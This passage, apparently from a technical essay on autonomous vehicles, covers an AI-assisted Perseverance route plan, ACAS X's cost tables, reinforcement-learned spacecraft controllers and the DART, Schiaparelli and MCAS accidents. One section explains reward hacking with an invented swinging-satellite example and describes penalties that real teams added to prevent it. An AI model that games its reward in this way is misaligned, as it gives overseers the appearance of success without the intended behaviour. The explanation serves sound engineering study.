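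A vehicle can use both, with rules to set its goal and search to find a way to reach it. Dennis describes a search-and-rescue rover on which one agent chooses the destination, a route planner finds routes around obstacles, and a second agent selects a route and follows it. If the second agent believes the battery is low and the rover isn't already heading for the charger, it sends a message to the first agent, which makes the charger the new destination.

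### Language models as mission planners

Both designs need people to describe the vehicle and its actions by hand. A large language model, which learns from large amounts of text, might supply some of that knowledge and accept goals in ordinary language. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Toronto, tested this idea by using a language model as the high-level controller of a simulated spacecraft.

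Maranto used the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program to simulate a mission to explore Saturn's moon Enceladus. One scenario involved basic operations, another involved more advanced operations, and the third had a goal that the spacecraft could not achieve. The third is a useful test because a planner should recognise when no plan will work, as the survey drone's planner had to in strong wind. Maranto found that the models' reasoning and planning did not scale well as missions became more complex. Better prompting helped, as did carefully choosing how much authority the model had over the spacecraft. These findings apply to models from early 2024, which are far weaker than today's.

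Newer models still have difficulty controlling a vehicle directly. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four general-purpose models used camera images to set the steering and speed of a real Toyota Corolla as it drove slowly around a course of cones in a car park. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, but no other attempt by any of the models got past halfway. The car could keep moving while a model was processing, so a good decision could arrive too late. This delay matters less for a planner that prepares the next day's route while the vehicle is parked, which is close to how Perseverance's operators have used a language model.

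### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes that Claude, a family of AI models made by the company Anthropic, had helped to plan. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, led the work. Claude ran on Earth, so this was not onboard planning. It proposed waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human drivers normally choose these waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

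According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analysed orbital images and terrain-slope data. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's specialised language.

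Human drivers helped plan the routes, so JPL's description of a safe route made "without the input of human route planners" is too strong for the drives as a whole. NASA's caption to an image of the second drive, *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, says that human drivers determined the opening stretch using pictures taken by the rover. Anthropic also says that the engineers made minor changes to Claude's plans. At one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had.

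Anthropic says Claude had not seen those ground pictures, which is hard to reconcile with JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. At the corridor, at least, the drivers had information that Claude lacked, so the correction doesn't show how well Claude would have planned with the same pictures.

Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says they did this to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. But Anthropic credits the correction at the corridor to the ground pictures, which suggests that the human review added something the simulation didn't.

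Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. Its self-driving software, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints and has handled about 90% of the distance the rover has driven, according to Paul (2026), in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record*. On the second drive, AutoNav could choose routes only inside marked areas that NASA calls "keep-in zones", and the rover's track differed from the line through Claude's waypoints. So Claude proposed a route, people corrected and sent it, and AutoNav chose the exact path within limits.

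The drives show that a language model can produce waypoints that experts are willing to use after small corrections. Two drives are too few to establish whether its routes are better or safer than those of human drivers, and nobody drove a human-planned route over the same ground for comparison. The engineers expect the method to halve planning time, but this estimate comes from the company that makes the model.

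JPL has continued this work, and Verma (2026) writes in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the team is exploring generative models that would propose ways of steering AutoNav. Better routes alone won't let the rover drive much farther without help, because its position estimate becomes less certain as it travels. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* explains that people have corrected this by locating the rover on a map, which requires a round trip of messages between Earth and Mars. Verma also describes software that lets the rover locate itself on the map, so it doesn't have to stop and wait for an answer.

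## Decision rules computed or learned in advance

Perseverance's planner has time to search for a schedule, but a system that prevents mid-air collisions acts mostly in the last minute before two aircraft would meet, so it has little time to search. Engineers can instead do the computation before the flight and store the result as a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the agent may be in. In flight, the computer only has to estimate the current state and apply the rule. Engineers can calculate a policy from a model of how events are likely to unfold, or have software learn one by trial and error in a simulator.

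### States, actions, probabilities and costs

Both methods usually start from a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a problem in which an agent makes one decision after another and chance affects the results. It has four parts. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how engineers defined them for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), the successor to TCAS:

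- The states are the situations the agent may be in. In the version that advises pilots to climb or descend, a state consists of the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the system's previous advice.
- The actions are the agent's options. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible advisories, plus "clear of conflict", which means that the pilot need do nothing.
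- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. They allow for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for pilots who take varying times to respond.
- The costs record what the designers want to avoid. A collision has a large cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a smaller one.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the aircraft got there. Anything from the past that still matters must therefore be part of the state. The state in ACAS X includes the system's previous advice because the system could not otherwise penalize reversing that advice.

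The best action in each state follows from the Bellman equation, which is easiest to read in two lines:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = the smallest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. It is the immediate cost, C(s, a), plus the average cost of what follows. That average is the sum, over every possible next state s′, of the probability of reaching it, P(s′ | s, a), times the lowest expected cost from there onwards, V(s′). The policy takes the action with the lowest Q.

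Suppose the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert, and the system has one last chance to alert. The table shows whether it alerts in two invented encounters.

| Encounter | Collision risk if silent | Collision risk with an alert | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of an alert | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015 | Alert |
| Wide | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 | Silence |

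In the wide encounter, the system stays silent even though a collision is eight times as likely as it would be with an alert. This is consistent with the written objective, which is to minimise the total cost of collisions and alerts. An alert would lower the collision risk by 0.007, which reduces the total cost by less than the 0.01 that the alert adds. With these numbers, the system alerts only when doing so lowers the collision risk by more than one percentage point.

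That silence would be a failure if the system's only objective were to minimise collision risk, because it would then alert whenever an alert reduced the risk at all. But designers also penalise alerts, because unnecessary ones distract pilots and teach them to distrust the system, and TCAS came to produce many of them as traffic grew. Validation has to establish whether 0.01 is the right penalty.

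The same equation also determines when to wait. Suppose that ten seconds earlier, the other aircraft is equally likely to end up in the close or the wide encounter. The lowest costs in those encounters are 0.015 and 0.008, so waiting has an expected cost of 0.0115. If alerting at that point would leave a collision risk of 0.004, its total cost would be 0.014, so the system waits. If it could not alert later, staying silent would have an expected cost of 0.019, and the system would alert immediately.

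Katz and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified policy with three actions: climb, descend and no advisory. When two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude and still have some time left, the best action is often no advisory, because it will soon be clearer whether the other aircraft will pass above or below. The policy also gives no advisory in some states where a collision is imminent and neither climbing nor descending would prevent it, because an alert would add a penalty without preventing the collision. This follows correctly from the model, but it relies on the model being right that the collision is unavoidable. Designers who would rather have the pilot try to avoid it anyway have to change the penalties or the model.

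### How ACAS X uses its table

To compute the policy, engineers divide each continuous quantity, such as altitude difference, into a limited number of values. The program starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet, where it is already clear which states are collisions. It then works backwards, using the costs at each time step to compute the costs one step earlier. This method, called dynamic programming, produces a table with a cost for every combination of state and action. Engineers load this table onto the aircraft.

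In flight, the exact state usually falls between the table's entries, so the software interpolates, blending the nearest ones. Imperfect sensors also leave the exact state uncertain, so the software assigns a probability to each possible state and uses those probabilities to average the costs. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to the close encounter and 40% to the wide one. Silence then has an average cost of 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.008 = 0.0212, and an alert has an average cost of 0.6 × 0.015 + 0.4 × 0.011 = 0.0134, so the system alerts. It would alert whenever the probability of the close encounter was more than one in six, because a missed alert adds 0.015 to the cost in the close encounter, while an unnecessary alert adds only 0.003 in the wide one.

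TCAS decides using if-then rules. It extends both aircraft's current paths in straight lines and checks whether they come too close. If so, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after five seconds to let the pilot respond, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then chooses the weakest advisory in that direction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. Because each projection assumes one expected future, TCAS can do badly when people behave differently. Katz and colleagues count this as a factor in the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, where one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory.

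The difficulty with a table is its size. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists seven variables for each state and five possible horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to either side. If engineers allowed ten values for each of the six continuous variables and five for the previous advisory, the table would have 25 million entries. With twenty values for each continuous variable, it would have 1.6 billion.

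ACAS X limits the number of variables by summarising whatever its advice can't affect. Climbing doesn't change the aircraft's horizontal motion much, so the vertical table replaces all the horizontal quantities with the time until the aircraft are too close. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes neural networks trained to reproduce such tables in less memory.

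Some requirements don't fit into the table, so ACAS X adds further costs during the flight, for instance to discourage advice to descend when the aircraft is already low. The designers spent 15 months repeatedly testing the logic in simulated encounters and revising it, looking for an acceptable balance between keeping aircraft safe and avoiding unnecessary alerts. The table's costs were therefore chosen partly to produce behaviour that people had already judged acceptable.

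### Learning a policy from reward

Dynamic programming needs a table of manageable size and a model that gives the transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator in which an agent can practise. The policy is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The agent starts with more or less random actions and after each one receives a reward, a number that serves as a negative cost. A training program adjusts the weights so that actions leading to more total reward become more likely. The agent also has to keep trying unfamiliar actions, or it may never find better ones.

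Many training programs also use the Bellman equation. A second network predicts the total reward after an action, and the program compares this prediction with the reward received plus the network's prediction for the next state. It then adjusts the second network's weights to reduce the difference. Engineers normally freeze the policy before flight, so the reward affects the vehicle only through what the policy learned in training.

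A policy can earn a high reward without doing what its designers intended, a problem researchers call reward hacking. For example, designers might train a satellite to point at a target by giving it 1 point for every second in which its pointing error shrinks, with no other reward or penalty. In a five-minute exercise, a satellite that turns to the target in 30 seconds and stays there would earn 30 points. One that swings back and forth across the target would be getting closer about half the time, so it would earn about 150. Training would favour the swinging because the designers rewarded progress towards the target when they wanted the satellite to stay on it.

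Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, published the reward they used for a real satellite, the 4.2-kilogram InnoCube. In their notation it is:

reward = r − p_att − p_ex − p_smooth − p_rates

The main term, r, gives at most 1 point a second for approaching the target but up to 21 for being within about one degree of it and holding still. Moving away brings a penalty, so swinging back and forth doesn't raise the score. The other terms subtract points for remaining error, for turning faster than 10 degrees a second, for abrupt changes in the commands, and for turning at all.

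The researchers added the penalty for abrupt changes to avoid reward hacking. They were concerned that once they penalised fast rotation, the controller might switch between extreme commands, known as "bang-bang" behaviour. Like the penalties in Hamilton's story, each added term prevents only a problem that somebody has thought of.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of a contest between agents that flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced human F-16 pilot five to nil. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe Lockheed Martin's agent in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. That agent came second in the tournament and also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five to nil.

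An aircraft scored damage by pointing its nose almost exactly at its opponent from 500 to 3,000 feet away. It lost if its health ran out or if it flew below 1,000 feet. The simulator gave the agents noise-free readings of their opponent's position, speed and health, which no real fighter would have.

An untrained agent almost never gets into a scoring position by chance, so it would learn very little from a reward for damage alone. Pope and colleagues added rewards for intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping, and varied these rewards to train three policies with different styles. A fourth policy chose among them ten times a second.

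One of the three policies earned its reward partly by getting behind the opponent. The other two instead earned that part of their reward by pointing the nose at the opponent from any direction, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Head-on attacks made sense in a contest scored on damage, but Air Force training rules forbid human pilots from making head-on gun attacks in practice fights because the aircraft could collide. The rewards for these two policies, and for the policy that chose among all three, penalized flying too low but not flying too close to the opponent.

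The contest's results therefore show how well the agents fought under its scoring. Developers later trained agents to obey safety and training rules for flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16.

### Learned controllers in orbit

*PINGU* (2026) notes that researchers have applied reinforcement learning to many spacecraft problems in simulation but fewer on real hardware. Tests in space began to narrow this gap in 2025, starting with the simple tasks of turning a vehicle or moving it a short distance.

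On 27 May 2025, a learned policy controlled an Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) believe this was the first use of reinforcement learning to control a free-flying robot in space (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*). The policy received the robot's speed, rate of rotation, and errors in position and orientation, and commanded force and torque. Training rewarded the policy for reducing these errors and penalised high speed. It also varied the goals and the robot's mass so that the policy would not depend on one exact simulation.

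The robot attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes, including undocking, turning and moving half a metre. Its first attempt to redock failed. When the position error passed a set limit, the software switched to Astrobee's ordinary controller, which held the robot in place. The researchers suspect that the robot had misjudged its position, but they can't confirm this from their data. A human operator started a second attempt, which succeeded. In the tests on the ground, the learned policy drifted and rotated more than the ordinary controller. In the undocking in space, it did worse than a simulation of the ordinary controller, but it met Astrobee's criteria for success.

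InnoCube's first test followed on 30 October 2025. The network received 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the rotation rates and the speeds of the satellite's three reaction wheels. A reaction wheel turns a satellite in one direction by speeding up in the other. The network commanded a torque for each wheel once a second. It had three layers of 64 neurons and took 38 milliseconds to run on the satellite's small processor. The satellite settled within one degree of its target after 114 seconds.

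Shortly before that test, operators had limited the satellite's rotation to 20 degrees a second. The network had trained without this limit, so the researchers retrained it for another billion simulated steps. In December, the retrained network completed 13 manoeuvres in two series. In each manoeuvre, it brought the satellite within one degree of the target on all three axes and kept it there for at least 15 seconds.

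Unlike the simulated wheels, the real ones sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, and their speed readings jumped. The network still settled the satellite, but more slowly. In one series, this took 44 to 96 seconds, compared with 14 to 38 in simulation.

InnoCube's ordinary controller reached the one-degree target in only 5 of 13 similar manoeuvres. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the network, which they had trained to reach one degree. The satellite's original mission needed accuracy of only about 17 degrees, and nobody had tuned the ordinary controller for more. That controller also moved the satellite more smoothly. The team calculated both controllers' errors by adding up gyroscope readings, because the satellite had no accurate sensor for its absolute direction. The results therefore show only that the satellite turned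 by the right amount according to its gyroscopes.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test, in which a network chose where a small satellite should point and a conventional controller turned the satellite. The network had two objectives that could conflict, which were to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a mission direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun approached the mission direction, the network pointed the sensor away from the Sun. After about 1,250 seconds the satellite no longer met the pointing requirement, but it still met the Sun requirement.

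Avoiding the Sun should take priority over pointing at the target if sunlight could damage the sensor. A monitor that checked only whether the satellite was pointing at its target would have reported a failure. The flight also closely matched simulations that the researchers ran afterwards from the same starting conditions. However, this was only one encounter with the Sun, and the network might handle a different approach less well.

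In these tests, the networks stopped learning before they took control. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a spacecraft that trained an image-analysis model on board and used it to help control its orientation. Hobbs and colleagues point out that training on board limits how much anyone can test the software before it is in use.

### What designers can read from a table and a network

For any state in the ACAS X table, designers can look up the expected cost of every advisory. In the wide encounter, the expected cost is 0.008 for silence and 0.011 for an alert, so the system stays silent. The cost assigned to an alert would have to fall below 0.007 to change that decision. Designers can also plot the best action across many states, as Katz and colleagues do to show where the system stays silent. But the table's 25 million entries are too many to read one by one, and a plot shows only two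 variables at a time. The final advice also depends on the interpolation, the estimate of the current state and the extra costs applied in flight.

InnoCube's network has only about 11,000 weights, all of which engineers can inspect, but no single weight represents the target or the speed limit. The network outputs three wheel commands and doesn't score the alternatives. Engineers can test it on any state, but they can't tell from the weights where a small change in the readings would cause a large change in the commands, or whether the commands would make sense in conditions that training didn't cover. Djebko and colleagues warn that neural networks tend to do well within the range of their training examples and badly outside it.

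The networks that replace ACAS X tables are easier to examine because they give a value for each advisory and researchers can prove some of their properties. Hobbs and colleagues consider such proof methods impractical for complex spacecraft control because the methods work only for small state spaces and short periods.

Even a frozen network can give different answers to the same input on different hardware. Pope and colleagues found that outputs from identical copies of their software differed by about one part in a million between graphics processors. At 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. To address this, the team cut off the extra decimal places in the inputs and outputs.

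Changing the objective is also harder with a policy than with a planner, which needs only a new list of activities. ACAS X needs a newly computed table if its main penalties change. On InnoCube, operators could change the limits in the separate safety software by radio command, but the network needed another round of training to learn to stay within them.

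## What counts as acting according to an objective

Suppose the survey drone crosses the closed zone on its way to the site. A recording of its track shows that it went in, but at least four different faults could have produced the same track:

| Fault | What happened on the drone | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | The operator left the zone out of the written mission | The mission |
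| Wrong belief | The position estimate was 300 metres off, so the drone computed that it was outside the zone | The navigation |
| Wrong choice | The drone had orders to keep out, believed that its route crossed the zone, and took the route anyway | The decision software |
| Failed execution | The drone commanded a turn away from the zone, but a motor stopped | The motor |

Conformance is agreement between an agent's objectives and either its choices or their outcome. A choice conforms if the objective permits it, given what the agent believed at the time, and an outcome conforms if what happens satisfies the objective. With the bad position estimate or the stopped motor, the drone's choices conform but the outcome doesn't. With the zone missing from the mission, both conform to what the operator wrote, but not to what the operator meant. An outcome can also conform when the choice doesn't.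 For example, a drone that ignores its orders and takes the shortcut along the zone's edge may stay outside the zone because the air happens to be calm.

An investigator can classify a failure by working backwards from the event, checking first whether the vehicle did what its software commanded, then whether the written objective permitted those commands given the agent's beliefs, and then whether those beliefs were true. If the answer is yes each time and people still reject the result, the objective is at fault. Accidents seldom fit only one class, because several things usually have to go wrong together.

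### DART, 2005

NASA launched the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) on 15 April 2005 to show that a spacecraft could approach a satellite and manoeuvre near it without help from the ground. DART could not receive commands. Less than 11 hours into its 24-hour mission, it collided with the satellite, according to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the public summary of the official inquiry. DART was approaching at 1.5 metres a second when it hit, but its navigation software estimated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres a second. Both spacecraft stayed in orbit, and the satellite resumed operation.

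The false estimate of position and speed began with a GPS receiver whose velocity readings were wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, which adds up to a position error of 108 metres in three minutes if uncorrected. The software continually updated its estimate and compared it with the sensor measurements. When the two differed too much, it discarded the estimate and restarted from the GPS readings, including the faulty velocity. The new estimate then drifted too, so the software restarted about every three minutes throughout the mission. A setting called the gain determined how much weight the measurements received. Engineers had lowered it late in development, which left the measurements with too little weight to correct the estimate.

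DART's thrusters carried out their commands, and the commands followed from the estimate, so the failure fits most naturally under wrong belief. The spacecraft's second false belief was an overestimate of how fast it was using propellant, and it began its departure with about 30% still in the tank.

But DART also carried a sensor that could have measured the distance directly. The software would start using that measurement only after the spacecraft had flown through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres. The sensor kept supplying the satellite's direction with increasing accuracy, so DART lined itself up with the satellite without using the distance measurement. The designers wanted the software to use that measurement once DART was close enough, but the rule they wrote required DART to pass through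 a small sphere. If passing through the sphere counts as a goal, the fault is a wrong objective, much like the survey drone's "eventually home". If it was only part of the method for approaching without colliding, the fault is a wrong choice.

The same ambiguity affects DART's collision avoidance system, which activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before impact and used the same incorrect distance and speed. NASA found that the written requirements for the system allowed several designs, not all of which would have worked.

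### Schiaparelli, 2016

Schiaparelli was a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander that reached Mars on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the published version of the agency's inquiry, traces its crash to the opening of the parachute, which set the lander swinging. The lander briefly rotated faster than its motion sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily in one direction at the highest rate the sensor could register, although it was actually swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

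The radar then began correctly measuring the distance to the ground. The software calculated altitude by multiplying that distance by the cosine of the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. The cosine is 1 for a beam pointing straight down but −0.97 for an angle of 165 degrees, so a distance of 4 kilometres becomes an altitude of −3.9 kilometres, which is below the surface.

The software's next actions would have been appropriate if the lander had reached the surface. It released the parachute because the estimated altitude was below the limit for doing so. It fired the thrusters, then shut them down after three seconds because the lander's estimated energy, a combination of altitude and speed, was below the cut-off. Schiaparelli was still about 3.7 kilometres up, and it fell for 34 seconds before hitting the ground at roughly 150 metres a second.

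This too looks like a wrong belief, but the lander arguably also made a wrong choice, because it detected a contradiction and proceeded anyway. No altitude can be below the surface, and a radar pointing at the sky would have received no echo from the ground. The software compared the radar with the motion sensor, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. Its designers had assumed that any disagreement would be the radar's fault. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without radar, so after the time limit the software used the radar anyway, without rechecking the orientation. Tolker-Nielsen writes that the software "correctly detected an inconsistency" and then followed its instructions to combine the inconsistent data.

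The inquiry adds that engineers had believed the warning flag would last only 15 milliseconds. If it had, the landing would probably have succeeded despite the weaknesses in the decision logic, and nobody would have looked for them. The landing would have seemed to confirm that the same rules worked.

### MCAS, 2018 and 2019

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a function in the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. It countered the tendency of the aircraft's new engines to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original rule. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and the measured angle exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal surface at the tail to lower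 the nose. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again.

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered all but the last few. All 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 more than the right, and 157 people died. Indonesia's investigators listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

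MCAS acted on a false angle-of-attack reading, and given that reading it followed its rule. But the rule itself can be criticized as the wrong objective. It gave no weight to the pilots' actions, although a crew raising the nose 20 times is evidence that something is wrong. The pilots could stop the function, but the software could restart it five seconds after each correction, with no limit on the number of restarts.

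The accidents can also count as failures of execution, if the system includes the crew. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended movement of the tail and deal with it promptly. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the false reading behind it, so the test pilots did not face the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the reading also caused in the accidents. The NTSB found that real crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Investigators still disagree about how much this matters, and part of the dispute is about whether the system includes the crew. Ethiopia's final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the repeated nose-down commands and the false reading as the probable cause. AIN (2022) reported that the NTSB wanted the cause to include the crew's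 "inadequate use of manual electric trim" and management of thrust.

The Lion Air aircraft had flown with the same fault the evening before. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how a third pilot, travelling in the observer's seat, warned the crew that they were diving. The captain cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface, and the crew flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the surface by hand. MCAS received the same kind of false reading and applied the same rule on both flights, but the first landed safely and the second crashed. The outcome of a single flight is therefore weak evidence of whether the software's choices were sound.

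### Judging choices by beliefs

Dennis and colleagues think the most important thing to establish about a decision-making agent is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They check this with model checking, which examines every possible execution of the agent's program.

The proposal changes the property that engineers try to prove. In the notation used for the survey drone, an ordinary safety requirement is:

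G ¬bad

This means "always not bad", where "bad" might stand for being inside the closed zone. The belief-relative version adds an operator B, for "the agent believes that":

G B ¬bad

Now the agent must always believe that nothing bad is happening. Dennis and colleagues also describe this in words, as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but that is a weaker requirement:

G ¬B bad

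A drone that has lost its satellite signal may have no belief about whether it is in the zone. In that case it meets the weaker requirement but not the stronger one. The difference matters because an agent could satisfy the weaker requirement by never checking where it is.

Neither belief formula mentions a choice, and an agent can come to believe that something bad is happening through no fault of its own, for instance when another aircraft flies at it. Dennis gives a further formula in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that comes closer to the idea. With I for "the agent intends", it is:

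B(φ → F bad) → G ¬I φ

If the agent believes that doing φ will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends to do φ. A drone that believes the shortcut leads into the zone must therefore never intend to take it. But the formula doesn't rule out the shortcut if the drone gives it a 10% chance of ending in the zone, because the drone then doesn't believe that it leads there. To rule out such risks, engineers would have to define "bad" as a risk above some limit, such as 0.1%, and the agent would need beliefs about probabilities.

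The argument for verifying choices in this way has three premises:

1. Nobody can model the world completely. A proof that a vehicle will never collide is really a proof about a model, and its assumptions may lie so deep in the model that even the people who built it can't list them.
2. An agent controls its choices but not everything that follows from them. Dennis compares it with a person, whom others regard as acting safely if they considered all the information they had and competently made the safest decision they could see.
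3. Engineers can check sensing and control separately, using mathematical analysis and testing. The decision-maker usually receives simple signals from those parts, such as whether the fuel pressure has passed a threshold, so the number of situations it has to distinguish is manageable.

Engineers should therefore prove that the agent chooses well given its beliefs, establish by other means that its beliefs and actions are reliable, and then combine the results. This approach also distinguishes an agent that causes harm by accident from one that causes it knowingly.

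The premise about modelling is true, but it shows only that any guarantee about outcomes is conditional. A conditional guarantee can still be valuable if its conditions are explicit and usually hold. A proof that two aircraft stay apart as long as each pilot responds within five seconds is more informative about collisions than a proof about beliefs. The premise about control also slightly understates what the agent controls, because an agent can often choose to take another reading, compare two sensors or wait.

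### Shared faults and the duty to doubt

Checking parts separately works only if their faults are independent. DART's guidance and its collision avoidance could each have passed a check that it commanded the right action for a given position and speed. Both would still have failed in flight because they used the same wrong position and speed. NASA concluded that future spacecraft of this kind need collision-avoidance sensors completely independent of their main navigation sensors.

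Checking parts separately also depends on people knowing what each part needs from the others. Most of DART's team did not know that the navigation software used the GPS receiver's velocity output. The people who tested the receiver thought nothing used that output, so they saw no need to correct the error in it, and the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly.

Dennis and colleagues' reply to objections of this kind is that their method makes assumptions explicit. Anyone who wants to conclude that the spacecraft won't collide has to add a statement such as "the estimated distance is accurate to within ten metres", and others can then ask who has checked it. On DART, such a statement might have shown that both systems depended on one estimate. That might not have been enough, because an explicit assumption protects a vehicle only if somebody tests whether it holds. DART's requirements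 stated that the navigation software had to tolerate a velocity error of up to 2 metres a second, but the software could not cope with the real error, which was less than half that.

A proof that Schiaparelli's software acted correctly on its beliefs would have excused shutting down the thrusters, because the software had calculated that the lander was below the surface. Few people would accept that defence from a human pilot who had ignored a failed instrument check. In Dennis's own comparison, a competent person takes account of all the available information, which Schiaparelli's software didn't do. An agent therefore needs rules for when to distrust its beliefs as well as rules for how to act on them.

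Engineers can write some of these rules down. Tolker-Nielsen recommends checking that the altitude isn't negative, that it hasn't dropped from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within a second, and that the lander isn't accelerating downwards faster than gravity allows. In temporal logic, the requirement might be G(altitude_negative → ¬B landed), which means that the agent must never believe it has landed while the altitude is negative. The method of Dennis and colleagues could work well here because it tests the agent on every combination of incoming signals, including those the designers consider impossible. It would have reached the case in which the radar check fails and the altitude is below the limit, but it would have reported a fault only if someone had written a requirement that this case violated.

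Detecting a possible error helps an agent only if it has a better action available. A falling lander can't wait for certainty, and Schiaparelli had no other way to land once its orientation estimate was in doubt. The inquiry thought engineers could have provided one, since the radar could have helped to establish which way was down. MCAS did have a safe alternative, because pilots were flying the aircraft and it could have not moved the stabilizer. But MCAS did not compare the aircraft's two angle-of-attack readings, although Boeing meant the cockpit displays of every 737 MAX to show a warning when they differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. According to KNKT, a software mistake limited that warning to aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not selected.

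### Agents without readable beliefs

The proposal also needs an agent whose beliefs and intentions people can identify. Dennis accepts that when a neural network controls a system, the reasons for its actions are often opaque, and recommends agents with explicit reasons instead. InnoCube's network, for example, receives a pointing error and rotation rates, which engineers could treat as its beliefs about the present. But no part of the network is labelled as a belief that a command will lead to danger, so engineers cannot apply the formula about intentions.

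ACAS X lies in between. Engineers can use its table to find cases where it stays silent even though an alert would be safer, and can then argue about whether that choice conforms to its objective. On a vehicle that combines a rule-based agent with a network, the agent could decide when to hand control to the network, and engineers could verify that decision. They would need other evidence for what the network does once it has control.

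Even where the method applies, it removes only one of the four faults, the wrong choice, which was not the main fault in any of the three cases. Had each system acted perfectly on its beliefs, DART would still have headed for its target, Schiaparelli would still have fallen, and MCAS would still have lowered the nose. These three well-known accidents are not a representative sample, and all three vehicles followed fixed rules that left little room for choice. An agent that selects its own goals and plans has more ways to choose badly, so proofs about its choices should be more useful.

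### Objectives that behaviour leaves undetermined

If engineers can't read an agent's objective, they might try to infer it from what the agent does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Ng and Russell instead started with the behaviour and looked for a reward that would make it the best available. They showed that many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour.

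The reason lies in what it means for behaviour to be optimal. Let Q(s, a) now be the expected total reward, instead of cost, of taking action a in state s and then carrying on with the observed behaviour. If π(s) is the action that the agent actually takes in s, the behaviour is optimal when

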